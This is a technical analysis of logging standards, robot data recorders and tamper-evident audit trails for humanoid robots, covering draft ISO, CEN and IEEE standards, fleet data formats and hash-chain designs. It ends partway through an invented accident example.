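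Requiring robots to "comply with IEEE 7001" would achieve little unless the regulator also set a minimum transparency level for each stakeholder group, probably a high one for investigators. Even then, two robots at the same level could produce very different records, because the standard doesn't prescribe a file format or sampling rate. A separate draft open standard for an ethical black box proposes a format for such data.

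### The international draft on AI logs

ISO/IEC 24970 comes closer to specifying a log. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage (*Two standards, one architecture*, 2026), and a project page from DIN, the German standards body, also lists a final draft (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The catalogue entry for the European version gives a publication date of June 2027. The details below come from the 2025 draft, so the final text may differ.

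ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) defines a log broadly enough to include time-stamped events, snapshots of the system's state, sensor data, outputs, decisions, error messages, information about the surroundings and notes added later. A typical entry has a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a measure of severity. Software errors, unusual inputs, user requests, suspected attacks and actions by a human overseer can all trigger an entry. Automated monitoring can also trigger one, for example when it detects that a model's performance is drifting.

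The table below applies this structure to the robot that kicked a child at a public display. All the entries are invented.

| Time | Source | Event | Data | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07.10 | Learned control model | Decision | Step left; model version and camera image identified | Normal |
| 14:03:07.35 | Person detector | Detection | Child 0.5 metres away, to the left | High |
| 14:03:07.38 | Safety function | Stop command | Stop sent to both legs | High |
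| 14:03:07.60 | Balance controller | Override | Step completed to prevent a fall | High |
| 14:03:07.72 | Left foot sensor | Contact | Unexpected force | High |

An investigator with all five entries could see that the model selected the step before the detector detected the child, and that the balance controller then overrode the stop. The last entry alone would show only that the foot hit something. The draft requires logs to make it possible to trace events to one another where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. This is useful for a robot with several layers of control, but the conditions leave the manufacturer considerable discretion.

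In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The list of things a log can contain therefore sets no requirements. The draft says that entries about events "should be timestamped", and that their order should match the order of events where feasible. On a robot with several computers, poorly synchronised clocks could easily put entries in the wrong order. In the example, the stop command comes only 0.03 seconds after the detection, so a clock error of 0.05 seconds could make the robot appear to have issued the command before it detected the child.

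Manufacturers choose what to log based on risk. Their technical documentation must explain how they decided which events were relevant, how accurate the timestamps are and what happens if the log's memory fills up. An auditor could test these explanations against real accidents and ask, for instance, why a manufacturer had decided that balance corrections weren't worth recording.

There is a reasonable justification for this flexibility. According to ISO/IEC's introduction to the draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and logging costs money and can slow the system down. Recording every camera image at full quality may be impractical for a robot that works all day. The draft allows the logging rate to vary, for example by increasing during a cyberattack. A humanoid robot could similarly keep detailed data for the seconds around a fall or contact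 and much less for the rest of the day.

The draft also partly covers remote control. It defines a "transfer of control" as a change in who or what controls the system, and the technical documentation must specify any interaction with human controllers. Manufacturers could use these terms to log each handover between person and machine.

The largest gap for a regulator is the lack of a compulsory data format. The draft includes a model for structuring the data, but only as an example. It requires each manufacturer to document its own structure, which helps an investigator examining one robot. But someone combining logs from ten manufacturers might have to write ten translation programs, and "contact" or "override" would still mean different things in different logs.

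### The European companion to the AI Act

Smith describes a deliberate division of labour between the two logging drafts. The international standard supplies the technical method, and the European one relates it to the AI Act. This follows the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. CEN opened the European draft, prEN 18229-1, to comments on 28 May 2026, and the draft's catalogue entry lists publication for May 2027.

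CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* links logging to the purposes in Article 12 of the AI Act, such as identifying risks and monitoring products after sale. The provider must decide how much traceability a system needs by examining the hazardous situations it could create. If the possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough to identify the harm and attribute it. For a humanoid robot, that could be far longer than the Act's six-month minimum, because engineers may connect an injury such as a broken wrist with a software fault only after several similar accidents.

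CEN's definition of an event also suits robots well because it includes an expected change that fails to occur. If a robot should have stopped when a child approached but kept walking, the missing stop would count as an event. Recording it is difficult, because the robot has to detect that it should have stopped. If its detector missed the child, another component, such as a contact sensor, would have to reveal the failure, or someone would have to find it later in the stored images.

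Traceability in the draft is narrower than an accident investigator would want. According to the draft, logs under Article 12 should let an authority or provider verify that the system was operating in line with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A robot could pass this test and still injure someone if the approved software, used in an approved place, produced a bad movement. The log would then show that the robot was operating as sold, but not necessarily why it moved as it did.

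An annex to the draft European standard sets out its relationship with the AI Act, but the logging duties for high-risk AI in machinery will now come through the Machinery Regulation. Following the standard might therefore give a legal benefit to the maker of a robot that infers customers' emotions, a sensitive use under the AI Act, but not to the maker of a system that uses machine learning to detect people. The Commission could solve this by citing a suitable standard under the Machinery Regulation too.

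Neither logging draft is a harmonised standard yet. The Commission has cited a related standard, EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk AI. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the announcement to 19 October 2026. Quality management concerns a firm's procedures, such as who approves a change and how staff handle complaints. Good procedures may lead to better logs, but they don't determine what a robot records.

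### What the robot safety standards record

One part of ISO 10218 covers the industrial robot itself, and the other covers how an integrator builds it into a working installation. They deal with measures such as emergency stops, speed limits and guards, and with the information that must accompany the machine, including how quickly it stops. An investigator can use these documents to find out how the robot should have behaved, but not what it did on a particular day.

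None of three existing ISO standards fully covers a walking robot that carries boxes in a factory, although parts of each may be useful in assessing it. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, which BSI published, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that actively balance. ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial settings.

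The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that could resemble a humanoid household helper. It addresses hazards and protective measures but does not specify an accident record. The new edition covers service robots more generally, so it could be relevant to robots that greet shoppers or guide visitors.

ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap in factories and warehouses. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which experts can still change it substantially. Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that the standard had no announced publication date. DIN's *Robotics* shows that a project to adopt it as a European standard began in March 2026.

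The draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged robots with arms. A humanoid torso on a broad wheeled base that stays upright when switched off would not meet the definition, even if it had the same arms and learned control model as a walking robot. The draft also excludes robots whose travel is entirely under a person's control, so a robot that someone steers continuously and remotely would need another standard.

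An even more important limit is that the draft, the standard most clearly designed for walking robots, applies only to workplaces where the public is excluded or restricted. It will therefore leave out many of the places where strangers meet these robots. Manufacturing and warehousing together accounted for about 18% of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Some laboratories and data-collection centres may also qualify as industrial environments, but a shop or theme park generally would not.

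Le Fil Robotique points out that the relevant standard depends on how a robot is used, not on what it looks like. This is awkward for a general-purpose robot, which could unload a lorry behind a barrier in the morning and stack shelves among customers in the afternoon, running the same software but falling under a different safety standard. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes a possible remedy, a standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots, but that standard was only a working draft in April 2026.

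American standards treat fleets more directly. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the ANSI/A3 R15.08 series on industrial mobile robots includes a part on systems made up of several robots. A part published in 2026 sets out users' responsibilities for operating them safely. The series treats fleet safety as a job for integrators and operators, which is different from a regulator's task of comparing several operators.

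ISO 25785-1 addresses hazards, and its stated scope doesn't cover logs. It could still affect what a robot records. For example, if the final text requires a robot to detect an impending fall and move to a safe position, manufacturers will need to test that function, and they could log the signals they use. But unless a standard or law requires manufacturers to save those signals during ordinary use, an investigator can't count on finding them.

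### What experts found missing

An IEEE study group led by Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International examined these gaps. Prather and Keller (2025) concluded in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that the existing framework was not designed for humanoid robots. Most robot standards assume a machine is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. The group focused on three needs: a way to classify humanoid robots, tests of stability, and guidance on how they interact with people.

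The group makes a strong case for treating stability as the most urgent problem. Using a database of more than 160 models, it put the average humanoid robot at 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. Nearly all have hard outer surfaces. Industrial robots designed to work beside people limit the force of any contact, but a humanoid robot can injure someone by falling on them. The group also expects future robots to hold people, for example when helping an elderly person out of bed, which the standard for collaborative robots does not cover.

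These gaps affect records as well as design. Suppose two manufacturers' robots each fall once in 1,000 hours and twice sit down abruptly to avoid falling. One manufacturer might report one fall, while the other might count the abrupt sits as falls and report three. A regulator would then wrongly conclude that one model was three times as dangerous as the other. A shared definition of a fall would improve a dashboard more than additional data would.

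Classification matters because a wheeled robot that stays upright without power should probably not have the same benchmark for falls as a two-legged one. A robot in a fenced warehouse shouldn't have the same benchmark for contacts as one in a crowded shop. The study group proposed that ASTM International should lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. This division is sensible, but it requires all three organisations to use the same categories. The group warned that separate efforts could produce conflicting requirements.

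Singapore's white paper on embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine, starts from the problems firms face when they try to use robots. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore drew on a July 2025 workshop with more than 140 industry representatives and identified five gaps: data governance and privacy, the safety and reliability of AI in business systems, workplace safety, interoperability, and certification of quality and performance.

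Data governance is the topic closest to audit trails. Firms may use data from a working robot to improve its model, which raises questions about how to store, reuse, secure and audit that data. The paper also treats poor data handling as a possible safety problem, because a robot that learns from incomplete records may respond badly to people. The same recordings could serve as both training material and evidence, but a developer may want to clean and relabel them, while an investigator needs an untouched copy.

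The paper also describes practical problems that can arise without common rules. Buyers and suppliers may negotiate special data clauses for each contract, which slows purchases, and firms may hesitate to share the operating data needed to check that robots are safe. This suggests that a standard for sharing data could benefit manufacturers as well as regulators, although the firms with the most data may be reluctant to give up a commercial advantage.

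### Data formats for fleets

Industry has made the most practical progress on interoperability. Warehouses often use mobile robots from several manufacturers, and their software has to track where each robot is and whether it is free. Several common formats exist for sharing this information, and they are natural candidates for sending data to a dashboard.

VDA 5050, developed by Germany's automotive and engineering industry associations, is an interface through which a control system sends orders to automated vehicles and receives their status. MassRobotics, a non-profit robotics organisation in Boston, published its interoperability standard in 2021 so that robots from different manufacturers could share basic information about themselves. Open-RMF, which grew out of work in Singapore's healthcare sector, is open-source software rather than a formal standard. It coordinates robot fleets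 with one another and with lifts and doors.

| Information | VDA 5050, version 2 | MassRobotics | Open-RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Manufacturer and serial number | Manufacturer, model and serial number | Fleet, robot name and model |
| Movement | Position, heading and speed | Position, speed and planned path | Position, floor and planned path |
| Work | Current order, actions and their status | Operating state and destination | Current task and operating mode |
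| Energy | Battery charge | Battery charge and remaining running time | Battery charge |
| Problems | Errors, emergency stop and breach of the protective area | Error codes | Emergency or error mode |

These fields suit a vehicle that moves across a floor, but a humanoid robot can kick someone while its position on the map barely changes. A fleet system might receive the same coordinates, a speed of zero and a battery level of 71% before and after the kick. With VDA 5050, it might also receive a signal that someone had entered the protective area. The standard status message would not show which layer of control caused the kick, because it has no fields for camera images, joint movements or the action the model chose.

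Long gaps between status messages are another problem. A vehicle using version 2 of VDA 5050 sends its status when something relevant happens and at least every 30 seconds. In 30 seconds, the middle layer of Figure's Helix 02 system would set joint targets 6,000 times. An event can trigger an extra message only if the software detects it. A manufacturer could add more detail in free-text fields, but other firms' software would be unable to interpret it.

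Fleet formats are still useful for other regulatory work. Serial numbers could link an accident to a particular robot, and a history of operating modes could show how many hours that robot worked automatically. Those hours would be a start on measuring exposure. They would not show how many people were nearby, though breaches of the protective area might roughly indicate this. A regulator could reasonably use an existing format for routine figures and obtain the detailed decision record only after an incident.

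New work may extend data exchange beyond vehicle fleets. ISO's *Robotics — Infrastructure for robot applications*, registered as a project in November 2025, describes a planned series on how multiple robots should exchange data with the buildings and other infrastructure around them. It is intended for system integrators and facility owners, so it could help a humanoid robot call a lift without giving accident investigators any more information.

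### The standards compared

The statuses below are the latest known in early December 2026. For drafts, the contents may change before publication.

| Standard or format | Status | What is recorded | Who can read it | Does it cover humanoid robots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Published | Depends on the level chosen; for investigators, higher levels include decisions and reasons | Depends on the group and level | Yes, as autonomous systems |
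| ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | Published | No log; a classification of information about AI systems | Depends on how a firm uses it | Their AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Events selected according to risk; can include inputs, outputs and decisions | Separate provisions for providers, users and third parties | Their AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft open to comments from May 2026 | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | Provider, deployer and authorities, under the AI Act | Their AI systems, but its legal link is to the AI Act |
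| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Design and safety information; not a decision log | Mainly integrators and users | Partly; does not address the risks of mobility |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Published; new edition in final approval in September 2026 | Design and safety information; not a decision log | Mainly manufacturers, assessors and users | Some personal care robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | No logging duty in its stated scope | Not specified in its scope | Actively balancing robots in industrial settings |
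| ISO/IEC 25870 | Proposal | Data elements for reports of AI incidents | Not yet settled | Potentially, through their AI systems |
| VDA 5050 | Published | Position, orders, battery, errors and safety status | Operator's fleet system | Usable for basic status; designed for vehicles |
| MassRobotics standard | Published | Identity, position, battery and errors | Operator's fleet system | Usable for basic status; designed for mobile robots |
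| Open-RMF | Available open-source software | Position, task, mode and battery | Operator's fleet system | Usable for basic status; designed for mobile robots |
| Common decision record for learned control models | Missing | Would include inputs, model version, chosen movement and overrides | Not settled | Not applicable |
| Common measures of falls, contacts and exposure | Missing | Would include counts and hours near people | Not settled | Not applicable |

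## How a data recorder on each robot would work

Researchers have been proposing designs for robot data recorders since 2017. In the best-known proposal, *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant internal state. Without one, in their view, investigators cannot discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and so cannot establish who was responsible. They also argued that the public was unlikely to trust robots without recorders. This second claim is harder to show, since people trust many machines that record nothing.

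The recorder is called an "ethical black box", although it makes no moral judgements. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *the open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, the word "ethical" reflects the view that deploying a social robot (one that interacts with people) without a recorder would be irresponsible.

Winfield described the basic layout in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). The robot's controller sends sensor readings, motor data and decisions to the recorder, and the recorder sends nothing back. A recorder that could send commands would be another possible cause of any accident. But Winfield also hopes robots will use their own records to answer "why did you just do that?", which conflicts with the one-way rule because the robot would have to read the recorder.

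Storage is limited, so the newest data overwrites the oldest. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, note that an aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's as little as 30 seconds. They would expect a recorder on Pepper, for example, a wheeled humanoid with 25 sensors and 20 motors, to store compressed camera images, sound, touches on the robot's screen, motor commands, joint positions, speech, battery level, connection status, location and the main decisions of the robot's software.

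### The draft open standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft specification. It covers only the data and its format, and defines three types of record. One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and a responsible person, with contact details. One "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest. All the other records are "robot data", which describe what the robot sensed, did and decided. When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest robot data.

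Every field starts with a four-character label. The draft's sample of a robot data record comes from a simple two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors:

| Line in the record | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RD | This is a robot data record |
| recS 017:00000nnn | It has 17 fields; the sample leaves the number of characters open |
| ebbD 2022:04:20 | Date on the recorder's clock |
| ebbT 16:40:20:000 | Time on the recorder's clock, to the millisecond |
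| batL 255 | Battery level, with no unit |
| actV 001:-175.54 | Measured angle of the left wheel |
| actV 002:102.09 | Measured angle of the right wheel |
| irSe 001:0.05 (and the same for sensors 2 to 5) | Five infrared sensors with the same low reading |
| irSe 006:0.23 | A much higher reading, presumably from the obstacle |
| irSe 007:0.15 | A higher reading from the next sensor |
| irSe 008:0.05 | A low reading again |
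| decC 0020:obstacle detected | Decision number 20 and the reason for it; here, the robot turns left to avoid something on its right |
| wifi 1:255 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS CFA3569A | Checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the record |

An investigator can follow this robot's behaviour from start to finish. Two sensors detected an obstacle, the software selected a left turn, and the wheels moved in opposite directions, as they would to turn on the spot. But the investigator would need the manufacturer's code book to know that decision 20 means a left turn, because the draft lets each manufacturer or operator assign the numbers.

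The sample also breaks the draft's rules. It omits the time on the robot's clock, which the draft requires in case that clock and the recorder's disagree. It gives a signal strength of 255 in a field with room for two digits. Its checksum has eight hexadecimal characters, or 32 bits, although the draft specifies a 64-bit function. These errors are easy to correct, but software that reads records from many manufacturers depends on an exact format.

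The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and events such as a user's command whenever they happen. In an example of this timing, a "Run" command has the same time as a "Halt" command eight records earlier. This is almost certainly a typing error, but in a real log it would leave an investigator unsure whether someone had told the robot to stop or to go.

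Two seconds is far too long for a humanoid robot, because a kick could begin and end between two records. The draft's intervals are defaults, which a manufacturer could shorten. A manufacturer could also leave out nearly everything, because the only operational data the draft requires in these records is the time. Joint positions, images and decisions are all optional, as are the robot's serial number and version in the meta data record.

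### What a learned control model needs

The draft's decision field suits a robot that picks from a list of named actions. A learned control model instead produces a stream of joint movements, and no part of the network writes "obstacle detected" before the leg moves. The early case for recorders relied heavily on a different kind of software. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, published in 2017, the same year as the original proposal, expected a recorder to reveal "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision" by storing the internal states of a module that reasoned about ethics. A recording of a neural network's internal states would be millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons.

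The recorder should instead save what an engineer needs to run the same decision again. This means adding or expanding the following fields:

| Field | What the recorder would store | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software version | A digital fingerprint of the model file, and the version of every other control program | Did an update change the behaviour? |
| Instruction received | The exact words or command, its sender and its time | Who asked for this? |
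| Input images | The frames the model used, with the time each camera took them | Was the person visible? |
| Chosen action | The movement the model requested | Did the model choose the harmful movement? |
| Measured movement | The joint positions and forces that followed | Did the body do what the model requested? |
| Confidence | The model's estimate that it would succeed, if it produces one | Did the robot have a warning sign? |
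| Safety stops | The trigger, the time and the robot's response | Did the last safeguard work? |
| Remote-operator takeovers | The start and end of each takeover, the operator's identity and the commands sent | Was a person in control? |

The version field needs to hold more than the model's name, because developers can change a model and keep its name, especially if it runs on a remote server. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which describes a system for auditing software agents, deals with this by recording both the model the user requested and the model the provider reports. A fingerprint of the file would be better evidence for a model stored on the robot. The draft standard's single meta data record would also need to change, because if an update overwrote the old version number, the recorder would hold no evidence of which software had been running before the update.

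The recorder should store the chosen action and the measured movement in separate fields because a robot often fails to carry out the chosen action. *LogLook* (2026) describes a simple version for a robot arm. Its log gives each command with the gripper's opening and height immediately afterwards, or "NOT EXECUTED" if the motion planner rejected the command. On a humanoid robot, the balance controller may also alter the movement. Without both fields, an investigator could blame the model for a movement that another part of the control system caused.

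The model's confidence is the least reliable field in the record. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that the confidence of vision-language-action models did not match how often they succeeded. They proposed two corrections, one of which combines the model's answers to different wordings of the same instruction. A confidence of 0.95 in one accident record does not show that the robot had good grounds for its movement, but the raw number is still worth storing because an auditor can compare it with results across thousands of tasks.

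Some models, such as the one in *LabVLA* (2026), build each movement from random noise. For these models, the recorder also needs to save the noise or the seed number that generated it. Otherwise, the same images and instruction may produce a different movement when an engineer runs the model again.

A robot's own explanation cannot replace these fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for software agents that stores the model's proposed action, the checks on it, any human approval, the action that followed and its effects. It deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning because such reasoning varies between models and versions, raises privacy and ownership problems, and the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it. A robot's recorder could still keep any explanation the robot gave to a user, marked as speech.

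All the fields need a common clock. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics*, calculate that if a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2 metres a second, a timing error of 100 milliseconds makes the distance between them wrong by 0.2 metres. An investigator can use the draft standard's two clock fields to work out the difference between the clocks and correct for it.

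Manufacturers wouldn't have to invent most of this. Each training example in LabVLA already contains images from several cameras, joint states, the actions carried out and the instruction. Liu and colleagues are helping to write an ISO standard for humanoid robot datasets, ISO/WD 26264-1, which is still a working draft. It is meant to make training data reusable, but a recorder could borrow its rules on time, versions and the origin of data. The main difference is that a recorder would have to keep the failed attempts, which LabVLA doesn't save and which an investigator would mostly need.

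### The Independent Conformance Monitor

In the designs above, the robot's controller supplies the data. If the controller is faulty, or its manufacturer has configured it to leave something out, the recorder will store inaccurate or incomplete data. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* proposes a separate component, the Independent Conformance Monitor, to produce evidence of how the robot behaved.

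The August 2026 specification has eleven requirements, written in the binding language of a standard. Each comes from a legal obligation or a physical constraint, and each has a test that an outside party can carry out. The tests are an advantage over the 2022 draft, which defines the format of a record but gives an assessor no procedure for checking whether the recorder works. The specification also derives three limits on what a monitor can do. The numbers in the illustrations below are invented.

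A monitor responds too slowly to be part of any system that has to react to danger. Suppose it takes 0.2 seconds to receive a measurement, compare it with a limit and send a stop command. A robot's hand moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel 30 centimetres in that time, before it began to brake. The robot therefore needs its own fast safety functions. The monitor can only record whether they worked, so a manufacturer could not reasonably count it as a safeguard.

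Calibration limits how small a deviation a check can detect, no matter how many readings it averages. Suppose a force sensor in the robot's wrist always reads 3 newtons too high and its readings also vary randomly by about 10 newtons. The random error of an average falls with the square root of the number of readings, so averaging 10,000 readings reduces it to 10/√10,000, or 0.1 newtons. The constant error is still 3 newtons, so a monitor with this sensor can't reliably detect whether the robot is pressing 2 newtons too hard.

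An auditor should worry most about how a monitor sets its reference, the record of normal behaviour with which it compares later readings. A monitor that sets its reference while the robot is still starting up can disable a check without warning. For example, a robot might draw 40 amperes while it stands up and 15 while it walks. A monitor that took 40 as normal would ignore a fault that doubled the walking current to 30, and its record would show hours of apparently normal operation. An auditor should therefore ask when the monitor set each reference, and create a fault to see whether the monitor catches it.

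The specification includes no empirical validation, on the grounds that its limits are derived and so don't depend on a trial in the way that a claim about accuracy would. But it doesn't show how often a monitor would miss a real fault, how many false alarms it would raise or what it would cost to fit to a fleet. Tests of other robot records give some idea of whether such records help investigators.

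### Logging in the robot's own software

The control software could keep the log instead, as it already does for developers' own purposes. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists what developers want after a run: sensor recordings, ideally with no loss of quality, and the changing state of the controller, the robot's behaviour and its joints. They also want software that lets them move back and forth through the run and view the robot in three dimensions. An outside device could not easily collect all this data, because many of the values exist only inside the controller.

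Developers also design their logs to answer their own questions. The software in *Habilis-$\beta$* (2026), which runs a learned control model, keeps a timeline of successes, timeouts, aborted attempts and interventions, some of which operators label by hand. The timeline helps measure how long a robot works without help, but it could record a dropped towel and an injured worker under the same label, "abort".

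Some control software also logs a reason for each decision. In one scenario in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026), the software detected a worker 1.5 metres away, stopped the robot and logged why. Outside reviewers could check such entries against the safety specification without seeing the model's weights, which manufacturers would probably welcome. A logged reason is good evidence only if the software used it to make the decision.

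Built-in logging is weak because the same program acts and records its actions. A crash may end the log at the moment an investigator needs to examine, and an update may change what the log contains. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for software agents, distinguishes what a framework "chose to log" from what actually crossed the network. On a robot, a separate recorder could capture commands directly from the cable that carries them to the motors, even if the control software logged something else.

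A separate device also leaves gaps, because it can show when the left leg moved and with what force, but not which instruction or image led to the movement unless the controller supplies them. Using both kinds of record would cost more but would let an investigator check one against the other. For example, if the built-in log contains a stop command at 14:03:07 and the separate device measured movement until 14:03:09, the investigator would have evidence that the robot kept moving for two seconds after the command.

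### How much data a fleet would produce

Video takes up most of the storage space. An imaginary fleet might have 1,000 robots that each work 16 hours a day and carry five cameras, with each camera producing 4 megabits of compressed video a second. Each robot's cameras would then produce 20 megabits, or 2.5 megabytes, a second. That comes to 9 gigabytes an hour, 144 gigabytes per robot per day, and 144 terabytes a day for the fleet. An event log of 10 kilobytes a second would need about 0.6 gigabytes per robot per day, 1/250 as much as the video. All the inputs to these calculations are assumptions.

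The table adds three options. One is a still image from each camera every ten seconds, at 307,200 bytes per image, the size in the draft standard's illustration. Another is full-speed joint data, assuming three four-byte values from each of 30 joints, 1,000 times a second. The last is a minute of video around each of ten events a day.

| What the recorder keeps | Per robot per day | 1,000 robots per day |
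|---|---|---|
| All video | 144 GB | 144 TB |
| Full-speed joint data | 20.7 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Still images every ten seconds | 8.8 GB | 8.8 TB |
| One minute of video for each of ten events | 1.5 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Event log | 0.6 GB | 0.6 TB |

The result depends heavily on the robot and its sensors. Liu and colleagues cite data rates from about 800 bytes a second for motion data alone to 246 megabytes a second. One remotely operated setup with depth cameras produced about 185 megabytes a second, enough for a single robot to fill 10.7 terabytes in a 16-hour day. The assumption of 2.5 megabytes a second therefore requires strong compression, which may blur details such as a hand at the edge of the frame.

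Each set of readings from the 30 joints in this example takes 360 bytes, so at ten kilobytes a second the event log could hold fewer than 28 sets a second, even if it contained nothing else. It would have to summarise the movement most of the time and switch to the full recording rate when something happened.

A firm could afford to store one day's video, which is 144 terabytes. Keeping all the video for six months, the AI Act's minimum period for logs, would take about 26 petabytes, and the robots would have to upload it from warehouses and shops or carry it around. Keeping everything would also amount to continuous surveillance of everyone nearby. Designs therefore tend to hold video in a short loop and permanently save only the footage around an event. In the example, the recorder would save the 30 seconds before and after a fall, a hard contact, a safety stop or a remote takeover. This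 cuts the amount of saved video by about 99%.

The recorder makes this saving by discarding whatever doesn't trigger it. If the robot's person detector misses a child and the contact is too light for the force sensors, the recorder registers no event and the loop overwrites the video. Most near misses are lost in the same way. The loop also overwrites records of ordinary operation, which an investigator may need to learn whether the robot had made the same movement safely 100 times before.

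A short recording window can also miss causes that develop slowly. Winfield and Winkle's study of accident investigation describes a fictional case in which an elderly woman falls at home and her robot fails to raise the alarm. The recorder's data for the previous 24 hours shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's sensors and that its own sensors were producing errors. The cleaner said she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which is the likely cause. Thirty seconds of video from before the fall would have shown almost none of this.

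The recorder could avoid some of this loss by keeping the event log and a few still images for much longer than the video, and by saving some randomly chosen minutes as a sample of normal work. A button on the robot would let a bystander save the last few minutes if something went wrong that the robot didn't detect.

### Making changes detectable

After a serious accident, the firm that holds the log may have the most to lose from it. The draft standard's checksum can reveal accidental damage, but it is non-cryptographic, so anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for robots to keep tamper-evident logs of perception, decisions and movement, and warns that such logs may otherwise be required only in response to an incident.

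The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. A good one gives a completely different string if a single character of the data changes. The recorder calculates a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, record i is the new entry and h(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. Suppose a log has three records and someone changes "contact" to "no contact" in the second. The stored hash h(2) no longer matches that record. If the person recalculates h(2), then h(3) no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old h(2). To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash as well.

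*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) tested a chain on logs from 103 simulated runs of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In separate tests on each log, Li altered a record, deleted one from the middle, swapped two adjacent records and duplicated one. The chain revealed all 412 changes and took up 1.72% more storage than a plain log. The plain log revealed none, but the comparison was weak because its reader checked only that each line was in a valid format.

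Recording events needn't be slow. Li's prototype took 52 seconds to write 500 records because it rechecked the whole chain before adding each one. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built for software agents took a median of about 48 millionths of a second per event. At that speed, 1,000 records a second would take up about 5% of one processor's time, though they measured it on an ordinary computer, not a robot.

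Hash chains work well with limited storage too. The recorder can store the video separately and put only its hash in the log. When the operator deletes the video under a privacy rule, the chain remains intact and still shows that the video existed. If the operator produces a video in court, anyone can check that it is the original.

A chain can show that nobody has changed the surviving records since the recorder linked them, provided that the checker has a trustworthy copy of a later hash. It can't show that the records were true. If a faulty sensor reported that nobody was near, the chain protects that false reading as securely as a correct one. It also can't show that the log is complete, because an event that never reached the recorder leaves no broken link. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals.

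The end of the log is especially vulnerable to tampering. In tests on a log of 10,000 events, a simple hash chain detected edits at nine of ten positions. It missed the edit to the final record because no later hash depended on it. Someone could also cut off the last few minutes and leave a shorter but valid chain. The recorder's owner could rewrite the entire log and recalculate every hash, or keep two versions and show each to a different person. In the tests, the simple chain never detected that two versions existed.

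The remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the firm. Once a regulator holds the hash from 10:42, the firm can't rewrite anything before 10:42 without being detected. The hashes are small and reveal nothing about the people in the room. If each of the 1,000 robots sent a 32-byte hash every minute for 16 hours, the regulator would receive about 31 megabytes a day.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, which let them detect every case where a log had two conflicting histories. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. They conclude that a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed in advance on someone to trust, and that a timestamping service may be simpler if they have. For robots, a regulator could be that trusted party. Whichever method a firm uses, records written after an intruder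 takes full control of the recorder are worthless as evidence. A published hash is also worthless if the firm has lost the log.

The design also helps protect privacy by encrypting each event with a separate key. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of 1,000 and keep the rest closed, and the auditor can still confirm that those three belong to the original chain. This protection depends on cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open every event in it.

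### An example: the dropped crate

Suppose that a humanoid robot in a warehouse drops a 6-kilogram crate on a worker's foot, eight hours after a software update. The accident and all the data are invented. The recorder has the fields listed above:

| Time | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:00.00 | Software version | Version 4.2 replaces 4.1; fingerprints of both model files |
| 10:42:11.00 | Instruction received | Move crate to shelf B; sent by the warehouse system |
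| 10:42:12.40 | Input images | Five frames, each with its capture time and hash |
| 10:42:12.45 | Chosen action | Lift with both hands, pressing with 62 newtons on each side |
| 10:42:12.45 | Confidence | 0.94 |
| 10:42:12.70 | Measured movement | 61 newtons on each side; crate leaves the table |
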